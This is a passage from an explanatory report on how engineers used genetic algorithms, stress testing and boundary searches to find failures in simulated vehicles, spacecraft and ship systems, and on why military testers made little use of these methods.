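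A win for the controller is much harder to interpret. If it beats every champion from a 200-generation run, the tester knows that it is strong against that lineage, but another run from a different random population might discover a tactic that defeats it. A sensible precaution is to evolve several lineages separately and keep some of them for a final test. If 30 per cent of all such runs would find a winning tactic, the chance that ten independent runs all fail to find one is 0.7^10, or about 3 per cent. This calculation covers only tactics that the simulator and the encoding allow, so it doesn't account for an enemy with a new kind of missile.

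A tester can also hold a finished controller fixed and evolve only the opponent. The controller's win rate against a given opponent then has the same meaning throughout the search. Cycling becomes a danger when engineers repair the controller after each search, because this is a slow form of coevolution in which people make the changes on one side. A repair against tactic C may bring back the old weakness to tactic A, and the engineers will miss it if they retest only against the latest opponents. To catch such weaknesses, they can keep every opponent that has ever beaten the controller and replay them all after each repair, which serves the same purpose as the hall of fame in coevolution.

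### Tests that give the most information

Tests can also evolve towards goals other than difficulty. Bongard and Lipson's method coevolves models of a hidden system with tests to perform on that system. A model's fitness depends on how well it reproduces the system's behaviour in all the tests so far, while a test's fitness depends on how strongly it makes the current models disagree. The researchers perform only the best test on the real system, add the result to the data and evolve the models again.

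For example, suppose an underwater vehicle drifts east whenever it tries to go north. In one model, a compass error turns it 10 degrees clockwise of every intended heading. In the other, the compass is fine and a current pushes the vehicle east. If the vehicle tries to go north for a minute at 2 metres per second, the models can both predict a drift of about 20 metres, so this test can't show which is right. If it goes north for a minute and then south for a minute, the compass model predicts that it drifts back west on the return leg and finishes where it started, while the current model predicts that it finishes about 40 metres to the east. The second test is no harder or more dangerous for the vehicle than the first, but its result rules out one of the explanations.

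This arrangement avoids some of the trouble with pursuers and evaders because the real system stays the same. A new model has to explain all the old results as well as the latest one, which prevents the population from cycling through the same models. If a model becomes too specialised, its predictions will differ from those of other models, and the tests will tend to target that difference. Disengagement can still happen when a test is too hard for any model to explain. Bongard and Lipson did not see it in the four applications they describe, but when it occurred in their later experiments, they set the test aside in a "test bank" until the models were good enough to use it.

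Two of their four applications concern robots. In one, the method improves the transfer of a behaviour from a simulated robot to its target. In the other, the robot has to diagnose an unexpected malfunction and recover from it. This is almost the reverse of the Naval Research Laboratory's search, because it infers the fault from the robot's behaviour.

A test that makes models disagree will not necessarily make a controller fail, so this method cannot replace a search for failures, but it could make the search more reliable. Trials on a real vehicle are expensive, so a tester could use the first few for the manoeuvres that best distinguish between rival versions of the simulator. If the tester then discarded the versions that predicted wrongly before starting the search, the genetic algorithm would find fewer crashes that could not happen on the real vehicle.

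## Search-based testing of autonomous systems from 2000 to 2026

After 2000, engineers used genetic algorithms to test a naval ship's cooling plant, a spacecraft's fault protection and an Army convoy vehicle. Other researchers also used earlier results to choose the next test, but they searched for the most likely failure, or for the boundary between success and failure, instead of the worst outcome.

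### Breaking a ship's cooling plant

McCubbin, Scheidt and colleagues (2007), in *Using Genetic Algorithms for Naval Subsystem Damage Assessment and Design Improvements*, searched for damage that would disable a ship's chilled-water plant. The plant's controller uses diagnostic software to infer from the sensors which parts have failed, and a planner then sets the valves and pumps to keep as many services running as it can. If the diagnosis is wrong, the planner's settings may do more harm than the original damage.

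Each member of the population was a set of broken components. A computer model of a Navy demonstration plant simulated the damage, the controller got one chance to respond, and each service still running earned points, up to a total of 57. The goal of the search was to find damage that reduced the score to zero. The researchers allowed only three broken components and ruled out direct damage to the services, because otherwise the search would have broken everything.

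All five runs found sets of three components that shut down the whole plant. With a population of 30 and 25 generations, each run tried about 750 of the 54,740 possible sets of three among 70 components. A random search might have done as well. If one set in 150 disables the plant, 750 random picks have a better than 99 per cent chance of including such a set. McCubbin and colleagues did not run a random search for comparison.

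They then looked for failures that were likely as well as severe, a goal close to the Naval Research Laboratory's minimal failing fault sets. The search tried to minimise this formula:

fitness = (1 + points) × product of the failed components' mean times between failures, in days

The last row of the table applies it to three valves that the first search had found.

| Failed components | Points left | Product (days) | Fitness (lower is better) |
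|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 1 | 58 |
| One pump | 57 | 20 | 1,160 |
| One valve | 50 | 30 | 1,530 |
| Three valves that shut down the plant | 0 | 27,000 | 27,000 |

All five runs ended with an undamaged plant. Two failed pumps multiply the score by 400, while shutting down every service divides it by 58, so the search lowered the score more by removing failures than by doing damage.

McCubbin and colleagues fixed this by scoring likelihood and damage separately. Their new algorithm kept every scenario that no other scenario beat on both counts, a set known as the Pareto frontier. One scenario on it, a broken pipe and a broken valve, left the plant with 20 points, while another, three broken valves, left it with 16. If the chance of a failure on a given day is one divided by the mean time between failures, the first combination has a 1 in 5,400 chance and the second 1 in 27,000. An engineer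 can compare the two and decide whether the extra damage matters, instead of relying on a single formula with a preset trade-off between likelihood and damage.

The last experiment used a genetic algorithm to search for a better design by removing some of the plant's 16 flow sensors while the plant faced five simulated explosions. The plant lost an average of 27.2 points with all 16 sensors and 11.4 with the best two. In one scenario, the explosion confused the diagnosis without destroying the plant, and the controller shut down every service when it had 16 sensors but kept them all running when it had two.

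A design that copes with five explosions may fail in a sixth, so the researchers repeated the damage search on the two-sensor plant. In five runs, it found no set of failures that disabled the whole plant. An unsuccessful search is weak evidence of safety, but the same search had succeeded every time against the original design. Unlike the Naval Research Laboratory's abstracts, the study describes a weakness that led to a repair and then a retest, although only in simulation.

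### A spacecraft with two-hour tests

In *Automated Test Case Selection for Flight Systems using Genetic Algorithms*, Barltrop, Clement and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory tested the fault protection of Dawn, a spacecraft that left for the asteroids Vesta and Ceres in 2007. Their test rig was much slower than a simulated vehicle. Each test took about two hours, so they could run 360 in a month if nothing went wrong, enough for 24 generations with their population of 15.

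The testers changed the genetic algorithm in several ways to suit this problem. It chose each parent through a tournament among about a third of the population. Only the order of the scores matters in a tournament, so one extreme score cannot dominate the next generation as it can in roulette-wheel selection. The algorithm also lowered the fitness of any scenario with many similar neighbours, because the testers wanted to find many different flaws.

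A scenario consisted of a mission phase, an area of the spacecraft, a type of fault and a detail of that fault. These choices depend on each other. For example, the science instruments are off during launch, so a fault in one of them makes no sense in that phase. If mutation changed the phase and made the fault impossible, the program replaced it with a random one that the new phase allowed. It also mutated the later choices more often than the phase, to keep most changes small.

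In an extended campaign, a planning program called ASPEN checked whether each scenario could happen. The check took tens of seconds and could make a two-hour test unnecessary. The Patuxent River testers had asked for such a check in 1994.

Barltrop and colleagues could compare the search with random testing because Dawn's engineers had already run a complete set of tests. The engineers had narrowed the possibilities to one fault at a time in a limited number of mission phases, then tested them in more or less random order. Barltrop and colleagues ran the genetic algorithm 1,000 times on the stored results and recorded how soon it found the four worst cases. It did no better than random selection for the first 15 tests, which were themselves random, but did clearly better after that. Random selection must run half of all the tests to have an even chance of finding a particular case.

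This is better evidence than any comparison from the 1990s because the results came from real flight software and the researchers knew the right answers. However, they tested different population sizes on the same stored results, which may have helped the algorithm a little, although they found that size made little difference.

The new campaign went less well. The testers had hoped to run at least 1,000 different scenarios in three months, but a bug in the test rig kept stopping the tests, and they completed 94 in two weeks. To find out what caused the bad results, they looked for features that appeared in the population more often than expected by chance. If a fault should appear in 5 per cent of valid scenarios but appears in 15 per cent, the search has probably favoured it because it causes bad results. One high-scoring fault, a failed bearing in a reaction wheel, appeared only once,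 so they could not attribute its discovery to selection.

In 94 tests for the Dawn spacecraft, Barltrop and colleagues found what appeared to be three classes of flaws. Two were in the scripts that evaluated the tests: one assessed the radio link incorrectly, and the other was too strict about where the spacecraft pointed relative to the sun. The third involved risky hardware settings and missing configuration steps, which they were still investigating. The score rewarded signs of trouble regardless of their source, so the search found errors in the test equipment as readily as errors in the spacecraft. Barltrop and colleagues took these results as proof that the method could point to flaws. The results are fair evidence of that, but the tests had not yet confirmed a fault in Dawn's own software.

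Barltrop, Lee and colleagues later presented the tool in *Nemesis Autonomous Test System* (2012) as a general framework for testing both traditional and autonomous systems. They described a "war game" between a system and its opponent on the test side.

### Predicting the next hard case

A tester can also choose the next test with a surrogate model, a quick approximation fitted to the results so far, instead of recombining old tests. Suppose a simulated aircraft clears a door frame by 4 metres in a crosswind of 2 metres per second, by 3 metres in a crosswind of 4, and by 1 metre in a crosswind of 6. A smooth curve through these points reaches zero clearance just below 7 metres per second, so the next test should use a crosswind of about 7. The prediction takes almost no time to compute, while the simulation it replaces may take minutes or hours.

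In *Automated Search-Based Robustness Testing for Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Kevin Betts and Mikel Petty found that both kinds of search beat random testing. They tested how well each method found the single hardest case and the set of 50 cases with the highest average difficulty. The second measure is closer to what a tester needs, but an average does not reward variety, so the set could consist of 50 versions of one collision.

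### Scoring a run against a written requirement

In the 1990s, researchers invented a score for each task, such as 50 / (50 + range) in the minefield, and the score did not always match what they wanted. In falsification, the tester writes a requirement and then searches for an input that makes the system violate it. The requirement is usually written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, with terms such as "always" and "eventually".

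A computer can turn such a statement into a number called its robustness. For the requirement "always keep the distance above d", the formula is

robustness = minimum over time of (distance − d)

Suppose the minimum distance d that a vehicle must keep from an obstacle is 50 metres, and its distance is 80 metres at the first reading, 58 at the second and 71 at the third. Subtracting 50 from each gives 30, 8 and 21. The robustness is the smallest of these, so the vehicle met the requirement with 8 metres to spare. If the second reading had been 45, the robustness would have been −5, with the negative sign indicating a violation. A search that tries to lower the robustness ranks a successful run with a value of 8 above one with 30, so it can use successful runs to move towards a failure.

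The robustness of an "eventually" requirement is the maximum value over time instead of the minimum, because the vehicle needs to succeed only once. For example, the same vehicle might also have to come within 20 metres of a recovery point at some time. If its distances from that point are 300, 90 and 15 metres, the values of 20 − distance are −280, −70 and 5, so the robustness is 5. If both requirements apply, the combined robustness is the smaller of 8 and 5.

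Robustness fixes a flaw in the minefield formula, which could rank a controller that always failed near the goal above one that often arrived. Every run that violates the requirement now scores below every run that meets it with a margin. Requirements with different units are harder to combine. If the vehicle comes within 8 metres of violating one requirement and finishes with its battery 3 percentage points above the reserve set by another, the formula uses the 3 because it is the smaller number, even though there is no agreed way to convert between the two units. The tester has to choose a scale, and a poor choice can keep the search working on the wrong requirement.

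Robustness also reflects only the worst moment, so a vehicle that spends ten minutes 58 metres from an obstacle gets the same score as one that comes that close for a second. Someone must also be able to write the requirement, which is easy for a minimum distance but harder for the Pilot's Associate, because experienced pilots might disagree about its advice.

A falsifier can use almost any search method, including a genetic algorithm. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020) write in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that earlier researchers used simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a local optimum. They contrast falsification with formal verification, which can prove that a mathematical model of a system never violates a requirement but has trouble with large systems. Falsification can handle much larger systems but generally cannot prove that no failure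 exists.

### Looking for likely failures

The run with the lowest robustness may be very improbable. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into another car's lane at the last moment. No driving software could avoid that crash, so finding it is little help in judging the software. They developed adaptive stress testing to look for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. Disturbances include gusts of wind, sensor errors and other drivers' decisions.

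The search treats the choice of disturbances as a game against the system under test. At each step it picks a disturbance, and it receives these rewards:

- the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, at each step before the end
- a fixed bonus, R, if the run ends in a failure
- minus the miss distance, if it ends without one

Adding the logarithms of probabilities has the same effect as multiplying the probabilities. Suppose three gusts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5 cause one crash, and three gusts with a probability of 0.2 each cause another. The product is 0.025 for the first crash and 0.008 for the second, and the sums of the natural logarithms are about −3.7 and −4.8. The search ranks the first crash higher, even though it includes the rarest single gust.

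The bonus R has to be large. Suppose R is 0 and a crash needs disturbances that total −40, while a calm run totals −5 and misses the failure by 30 metres. The calm run scores −35 and beats the crash. The same problem left McCubbin and colleagues with an undamaged plant. If R is 1,000, the crash scores 960. The search then looks first for a failure and after that only for a likelier one. It does not distinguish a slight collision from a severe one.

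Lee and colleagues used a version of Monte Carlo tree search, which board-game programs also use. It builds a tree in which each branch is a disturbance and each path from the root is the start of a run. In every round it follows the branches that have scored well so far, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new point, it simulates the rest of the run with random disturbances and uses the result to update its estimate for every branch on the path. A genetic algorithm scores a whole scenario once at the end, whereas tree search can keep a promising first 20 seconds and try many continuations.

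Many simulators do not expose their internal state, so the search cannot jump directly to an earlier point in a run. Instead, it controls the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same random events, such as gusts, so the search can return to any point by replaying the seeds from the start. Engineers can also use the seeds to reproduce a failure exactly.

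Lee and colleagues ran their main test on prototypes of ACAS X, which the Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace TCAS, the existing system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid colliding with another aircraft. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 rounds of search for each, and found a failure in 18.

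The 18 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often ACAS X fails, because the starting positions came from a model that favours close encounters and the search then chose the pilots' movements to make them more dangerous. In much larger sets of simulated encounters without such a search, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by 17 to 54 per cent compared with TCAS. For the other 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether failure was impossible or the search had missed one.

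In several of the ACAS X failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to respond to the first instruction. In one, the system told a pilot to climb while his aircraft was above the other, but he was below it by the time he responded, so he climbed towards it. The instruction to reverse came too late, and the near collision occurred 36 seconds into the encounter. Other failures occurred only when a pilot first manoeuvred against the advice, or when there were unusually fast turns and descents. Lee and colleagues judged these very rare in practice, and they reported their findings to the developers while the system was still in development.

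"Most likely" always means most likely according to the simulator's model. Here the model drew the aircraft's normal movements from a large body of radar data, which is a good basis, but it assumed that pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay. It therefore left out hesitant pilots who respond after seven seconds, however common they are in real cockpits. The Naval Research Laboratory's severity scale needed no probabilities, so a tester could use it for a fault with no record of past failures.

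Lee and colleagues also describe a version of adaptive stress testing that compares two systems. It runs both with the same seeds and rewards the search when the new system fails and the old one does not. This suits the repair problem from the coevolution experiments, in which fixing one weakness can bring back another. An engineer can simulate the repaired controller alongside the previous version and search for failures that occur only in the repaired one. In a master's thesis at Stanford, Moss adapted adaptive stress testing to systems that give a result only at the end of a run, and applied it to the part of a commercial flight management system that predicts an aircraft's path.

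### Looking for the edge of good performance

*Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, which the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built to help Navy test ranges choose the very few live tests they can run on an underwater vehicle. The tool looks for performance boundaries, where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in the outcome. The simulator's worst case may be a poor choice for a live test, since everyone already expects the vehicle to fail in that case.

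The example vehicle has to reach a goal on the far side of a 2-kilometre area and return to a recovery point before its battery runs out. Three square obstacles, each 400 metres wide, can lie anywhere in the area, so each scenario consists of six numbers, an east and a north position for each obstacle. Allowing 20 settings for each number would give 64 million scenarios. The simulator records whether the vehicle reached the goal and returned safely.

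In its first stage, the tool fits a surrogate model that predicts the outcomes of untried scenarios and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then chooses new scenarios where the predicted outcome changes steeply or where it has little information. If it looked only for steep changes, it would keep refining the first boundary it found between outcomes and miss the others. In the second stage, it groups the runs by outcome and picks out pairs of similar scenarios that ended differently. One illustration shows such a pair, in which an obstacle narrows a channel and the vehicle collides. When the obstacle is moved very slightly, the vehicle avoids the collision, estimates that the way round is too long for its remaining fuel, and abandons the goal.

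Mullins and colleagues checked the search on mathematical functions with known boundaries. They compared it with Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the tests evenly over the range of each input. On one function with two inputs, their search covered almost the whole boundary with fewer than half as many tests. A similar function with three inputs needed many more tests, so scenarios with six or 20 inputs may need even more.

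Those functions always gave the same output for the same input, unlike a real vehicle. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, added ocean currents and navigation drift to the simulator. They ran each of 40,000 scenarios ten times. The vehicle could detect obstacles with its sonar but had to rely on its estimated position to stay out of forbidden areas. Its planner did not allow for errors in that estimate. In three runs of the same scenario, the vehicle succeeded completely once, missed a survey area once and crossed a forbidden area once.

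With noise, a boundary becomes a strip in which the vehicle sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. If it succeeds with probability p, the variance of a single pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the variance is still much higher in the strip than where the outcome is nearly certain. Mullins and colleagues measured how far this holds by blurring the boundaries of artificial test functions. The search outperformed evenly spread sampling while the strip was narrow. Its advantage shrank as the strip widened, and eventually it spread its tests just as evenly, because the outcome was uncertain almost everywhere.

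The tool also avoids combining everything into one score, so testers can look for boundaries in safety and mission success at the same time and leave some judgements to people, such as whether the vehicle was right to turn back. But the search gives the same priority to a change between two acceptable outcomes as to a change from success to failure. It may also miss a small pocket of failure inside a safe region if no early test lands near it.

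Performance boundaries partly resemble the fault sets of the 1990s. If a controller tolerates a compass error of 7 degrees but fails at 8, then 7 is close to a maximal tolerated fault and 8 is close to a minimal failing one. The Naval Research Laboratory searched for the two sides separately, while the newer tool searches for both at once and does not require advance knowledge of which side is worse.

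Johan Stewart of the Applied Physics Laboratory led the tool's installation and deployment at the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Keyport, where testers also ran the field tests that Mullins described in his 2018 thesis. None of the 1990s methods is known to have reached that stage. At a range, a pair of scenarios on either side of a boundary can test the simulator as well as the vehicle. If the real vehicle succeeds in both, the simulator's boundary is probably in the wrong place. But if the scenarios differ by only 5 metres and the vehicle's position estimate is off by 10, a single run of each cannot show whether the boundary is wrong.

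### Drones, cars and an Army convoy

Genetic and other evolutionary searches remained in use, and many varied the behaviour of other vehicles instead of injecting faults. Zou (2016), in *Supporting Validation of UAV Sense-and-Avoid Algorithms with Agent-Based Simulation and Evolutionary Search*, searched for situations in which drones have difficulty avoiding other aircraft. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *AV-FUZZER*, used a genetic algorithm to change the manoeuvres of the traffic around a self-driving car, with a score that measured the safety margin left on the car's projected path.

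Simulation time remained a problem. AmbieGen, the tool in *A Search Based Framework for Automatic Generation of Testing Environments*, uses a simplified model of the system to estimate results without running the full simulator. Its developers tried it on a thermostat, an obstacle-avoiding robot and a lane-keeping car. They report that it revealed more faults than the available alternatives in all three cases, and that the faults were more varied.

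The recent study most similar to the Naval Research Laboratory's search was done for the Army. In *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software*, Hickey and Vlahopoulos (2026) tested the Robotics Technology Kernel, a set of programs that drives military ground vehicles. In their simulation, a lead vehicle follows a fixed path and a second vehicle, controlled by the kernel, has to follow it. The test program intercepts and changes data before it reaches the kernel, so the testers do not have to alter the software under test.

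The faults were attacks on the follower's satellite navigation. An attack could block the signal, shift the reported position by a constant amount or make it drift increasingly far from the true position. A genetic algorithm chose when each attack started, how long it lasted and how strong it was. The score compared the follower's driving with a run without attacks, using measures such as its distance from the path, its speed and how jerkily it moved. This distinguishes a vehicle that finishes normally from one that barely finishes, while recording only whether the vehicle succeeded would treat the two as equal.

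Hickey and Vlahopoulos wanted the search to produce severe errors, varied test cases and an even spread of failure types. It found several kinds of failure, including a large gap in the convoy, a timeout and a vehicle that drifted off the path. In the last generation, an offset of 1.1 metres combined with a drift of 0.1 metres per second caused a failure. After a minute, that would put the reported position up to 7.1 metres from the true one. The search's stated goals did not include finding mild attacks, so even smaller errors might be enough. The failures caused by drift resembled behaviour in other tests with position errors, so they are less likely to be artefacts of the simulator.

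They also write that the method finds many more conditions that cause failures than random injection does, though their abstract gives no numbers. A genetic algorithm concentrates on whatever fails, so it will usually produce more failing cases than random testing, but those cases may reveal fewer separate weaknesses. If 60 of its 100 tests fail in the same way, while 10 of 100 random tests fail in four different ways, the engineer learns more from the random tests. The goals of variety and an even spread of failures should help to prevent this, but the best comparison would count the separate weaknesses each method finds in the same amount of simulator time.

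Another 2026 study provides evidence that the genetic algorithm studies mostly lack. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber Physical System State Transitions*, presented in April, describes tests of a small uncrewed aircraft with SAFUS, a tool that uses fuzzing, a method of feeding a system large numbers of altered or unexpected inputs. The paper reports that SAFUS found several points of failure that the aircraft's developers had not detected, and that the researchers checked the simulated outcomes in field tests with physical aircraft. The result shows that an automated search in a simulator can reveal something about a real vehicle that its developers did not know, but it does not show that a genetic algorithm would have done as well.

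### Who cited the Navy papers

The flight testers at Patuxent River cited the Naval Research Laboratory's 1992 paper, but later projects with similar methods often did not. McCubbin and colleagues wrote that they were building on earlier efforts and cited the 2004 study of a ship's fire main by Anderson, Bonabeau and Scott. Their seven references include Holland's 1975 book but nothing by Schultz, Grefenstette or De Jong. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's paper on Dawn and the 2017 article on the Range Adversarial Planning Tool do not cite the Navy work either. Zou traced his approach to search-based software testing, which goes back to Miller and Spooner.

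This suggests that several groups arrived at the idea independently. That would not be surprising, because by 2000 textbooks explained genetic algorithms, and the only other thing the method required was a vehicle simulator. In 2019 Mullins and colleagues wrote that past work on searching for failures had used collisions as its only objective. But the Naval Research Laboratory's search had also looked for faults that a vehicle could tolerate, so Mullins and colleagues may not have known of it.

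A missing citation is still weak evidence, because a researcher can pick up an idea from a talk or a colleague without citing its source. The Dawn paper lists only three references, one of them about spacecraft thermal control, so the list is very little evidence of what the researchers had read. Later researchers also left at least one other study uncited besides the Navy papers. McCubbin and Scheidt worked at the Applied Physics Laboratory, which built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool ten years later, but the 2017 article on that tool does not cite their study.

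## Why weapons testers made little use of the method

Researchers working for the Navy and the Army returned to this kind of search several times after 1992, but the services rarely used it to test weapons before accepting them. Few testers wrote about genetic algorithms, even to reject them, so most explanations for the method's limited use rely on what testers wrote about other problems, such as simulators, contracts and pilots.

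### Where search appears in military testing

In *Probability Driven Experimental Design for Autonomous Systems*, Jones (2011) described a Draper Laboratory project similar to the Naval Research Laboratory's fault search. His team injected failures into a simulated underwater vehicle by cutting off a component, adding noise or shifting a reading by a constant amount. But they chose the tests with a reliability analysis and a standard statistical design. Jones also briefly described six other efforts to test autonomous systems, most of them run by the military services, and mentioned no automatic search for failures in any of them.

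Five years later, *A Holistic Look at Testing Autonomous Systems* (Scheidt, 2016), a talk at a national test and evaluation conference, did list a genetic algorithm among four ways to generate tests automatically. Scheidt worked at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and had helped to search for damage that would disable a ship's cooling plant. One of his sponsors was a Pentagon programme for testing uncrewed and autonomous systems, so the idea had at least reached people who paid for test tools.

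The clearest recommendation came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon but does not speak for it. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, favoured "adversarial testing", which concentrates tests where a system is most likely to perform unacceptably. In their example, a program learns to choose environmental conditions in a simulator that defeat the vehicle, while the vehicle's software learns to cope. This is very close to competitive coevolution. The report named the Range Adversarial Planning Tool as a prototype.

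Official policy is less specific. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the Department of Defense's procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It gives three examples of advanced test methods: differential testing, which compares the outputs of similar programs; combinatorial testing, which covers combinations of settings; and fuzz testing, which generates random and unexpected inputs. None of them is necessarily an adaptive search. Fuzz testing comes closest, but the manual does not mention using the results to choose the next inputs.

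The field tests at Keyport are the furthest any of these searches is known to have gone in military practice, and they used the Range Adversarial Planning Tool instead of a genetic algorithm. No weapons programme is known to have made a genetic search a condition of acceptance, though contractors and test centres may have used one without publishing the results. The uncertainty is greatest for the 1990s, since even Jones's talk came almost 20 years after the Naval Research Laboratory's first paper.

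### Few vehicles that made their own decisions

Testers may have made little use of the method simply because they had few autonomous vehicles to test. Jones reported in 2011 that people steered every deployed ground robot by remote control. iRobot's PackBot originally had many features for driving itself but later lost them. In *Experiences in Testing Autonomous Systems*, D'Amico and Young (2018) expected full autonomy in the near term for the smallest of the military's five classes of drone, but not for the three largest.

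These statements are good evidence of a shortage, but not that it kept testers from using genetic algorithms. The method also works on controllers in crewed vehicles. In 1994 Davies and colleagues saw the same testing problem in the F/A-18's flight controls, and the search on a ship's cooling plant needed no autonomous vehicle. D'Amico and Young themselves wrote that autonomy was "lurking" in existing systems, citing an over-the-horizon radar.

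Weak testing may also have helped cause the shortage of autonomous robots. Jones began his project partly because of low confidence in how autonomous systems would perform in difficult conditions. D'Amico and Young wrote that nobody would adopt autonomy without rigorous testing. If commanders preferred remote control because nobody could show that robots were safe on their own, better tests might have led to more autonomous ones. Neither talk shows this happening with a particular robot, so it remains a guess.

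The shortage is a much weaker explanation for 2026. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that on 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command dedicated to building and providing autonomous and robotic systems for the whole US military.

### Simulators and access to software

Faster computers removed the limit that the Patuxent River testers had faced in 1994, but testers still had to persuade others to trust a simulator. In 2016 Major General Robert McMurry, who led the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that his laboratory would have to do a lot of simulation because the real world could not provide the environment needed to test an autonomous aircraft. Defense One's *The Air Force Doesn’t Know How to Test Its Future Robotic Wingmen* quotes him as adding, "I don't know how that's going to square with the operational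 guys." The "operational guys" were probably the people who test aircraft under combat conditions.

Jones's results show why weapons testers might hesitate to use the method. His simulator had simplified sensor models and did not yet simulate failures of the vehicle's control computers. Some of his tests also set a 4-knot current against a vehicle with a top speed of 5 knots. He found this current too strong and suspected it was distorting the results. A genetic algorithm searching for failed missions would probably have filled its population with scenarios that included that current.

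Department of Defense rules require verification, validation and accreditation of any simulator that supports an operational evaluation. Testers check that the simulator works as designed and matches reality closely enough, and an official then approves it for a particular use. A genetic algorithm search makes this harder because it is likely to end in extreme conditions, where there are few or no measurements to compare with the simulator's results, since most come from ordinary runs. This would be a sensible reason to avoid genetic algorithms, though no tester quoted here gives it.

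A cheap simulator is sometimes enough. Scheidt argued that a simulator needs at least as much detail as the vehicle's decision software uses, and that such software usually relies on a simplified model of the world. If a route planner represents the sea as a grid of 100-metre squares, modelling every wave adds little to a test of its choices. A simplified simulator would not work for testing the response to a jammed elevator, because the outcome depends on how the aircraft moves. The cost of simulators therefore explains the lack of searches on flight controls better than the lack of searches on mission planners.

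Testers also need a copy of the software, which often belongs to a contractor. The 2024 manual tells test organisations to help programme managers write contracts that provide access to the developer's computing environment, trained models and software emulations of the real equipment. This suggests that testers cannot count on this access unless the contract provides it, but it does not show that a contractor ever prevented a genetic search.

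A search needs less access to the controller than many other kinds of analysis, because testers can run a sealed copy and change only the incoming data, as in the Army convoy tests. Access matters more after a crash. Haugh and colleagues argue that testers must measure the software's internal states to find out why it made a bad decision, so a tester with a sealed copy can reproduce the crash but may not be able to tell the contractor what to repair.

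A search program also needs more work before a test range can use it. D'Amico and Young wrote that test tools for autonomy must "mature", with stricter coding formats and mathematical checks. They also warned that overly strict or unusual tools could dramatically slow the fielding of autonomous systems. Neither the Naval Research Laboratory's abstracts nor the 1994 paper mentions anyone who would pay for this work.

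### Test plans written in advance

Testers could instead use the design of experiments, as Jones did in his project. In this branch of statistics, the tester chooses a set of tests in advance so that the results show the effect of each factor. Jones's factors were the strength of the current, its direction and the mismatch between the vehicle's map and the real sea floor.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
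|---|---|---|---|
| Current (knots) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Direction (degrees) | 0 | 90 | 180 |
| Map mismatch (per cent) | 0 | 50 | 100 |

Testing every combination of low and high settings for three factors takes 2³ = 8 runs. Four more runs with every factor at its middle setting bring the total to 12 and show whether the response between the extremes is a straight line. Jones then repeated the design with different failures. Covering 14 failures and a vehicle in working order would take 15 × 12 = 180 runs. His missions lasted about five minutes, so even in real time all of them would take only about 15 hours.

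Jones used a Markov model to decide which failures mattered most. The model calculates the probability that a vehicle moves from one state to another, for example from "working" to "sonar failed" to "lost". He changed each component's failure rate in the model to see how much this affected the vehicle's overall reliability. The sonars, the battery monitor and the two control computers affected it most. He planned to use this ranking to choose the most useful tests to run at sea.

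Managers can budget and schedule such a plan because they know every test in advance. But the plan can miss a failure that occurs only between the chosen settings. If the vehicle turns back only in currents of 2.5 to 3.5 knots, none of the 12 runs will reveal it. A search might find the failure if performance starts to decline at nearby current speeds.

Of these testers, Scheidt came closest to objecting directly to genetic algorithms. He called them "highly efficient" but "not predictable", and said that random testing was inefficient but gave even coverage and a fair comparison. Fairness matters if two contractors compete for an order, because a genetic algorithm would develop different tests for each of them, and the loser could object that its vehicle had faced a harder test. Scheidt did not state this consequence, and it would matter less if the tester only wanted to find defects.

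He also listed t-wise testing, a form of combinatorial testing that covers every combination of settings for any t factors. For the 20 faults with 11 settings each, covering all pairs takes at least 11² = 121 runs, because each run tests only one pair of settings for any two faults. Each run does this for all 190 pairs of faults at once, so testing the 19,000 pairs of active faults separately would take far longer. But most of the 20 faults are active in every run, so the vehicle will probably crash without showing which pair was responsible. This makes the method better suited to weather and software settings than to severe damage.

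Scheidt gave more space to "criticality-based" testing, which starts from the time available to deal with a fault. If a stuck valve would end the mission in 5 seconds and an operator needs 30 seconds to respond, the controller must handle it alone, but the operator can help with a leak that would take ten minutes to do the same damage. Testers can therefore focus on solvable faults that leave too little time for a person. In Scheidt's example, 4.17 seconds of testing covered every combination of failures that could cause a catastrophe within one second. He said this method gives provably correct limits, while a genetic algorithm only approximates them. Where engineers can list the dangerous combinations this quickly, they have little reason to use a genetic algorithm.

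Test plans also depend on requirements. McMurry said that the usual practice was to break a system's requirements down to its smallest parts, but that he did not know how to do this for an autonomous system. A genetic algorithm search has the same problem, because its fitness function needs a definition of failure.

A search result can be hard to use even when the requirement is clear. Suppose a contract requires an aircraft to land in crosswinds of up to 10 metres per second and doesn't mention sensor errors. If a search finds a crash in a crosswind of 8 metres per second with a height reading 6 metres too high, the contractor can reply that the aircraft meets the contract, and the government may have to pay for the repair. A programme manager might therefore prefer tests that directly match the requirements, though no document cited here records such a decision.

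### Failures found and the failure rate

Commanders want to know how often a weapon will fail, and a search for failures does not measure this. If 40 of the 1,000 runs in a search end in failure, that 4 per cent is not the failure rate in service, because the algorithm chose many of the runs for their resemblance to earlier failures.

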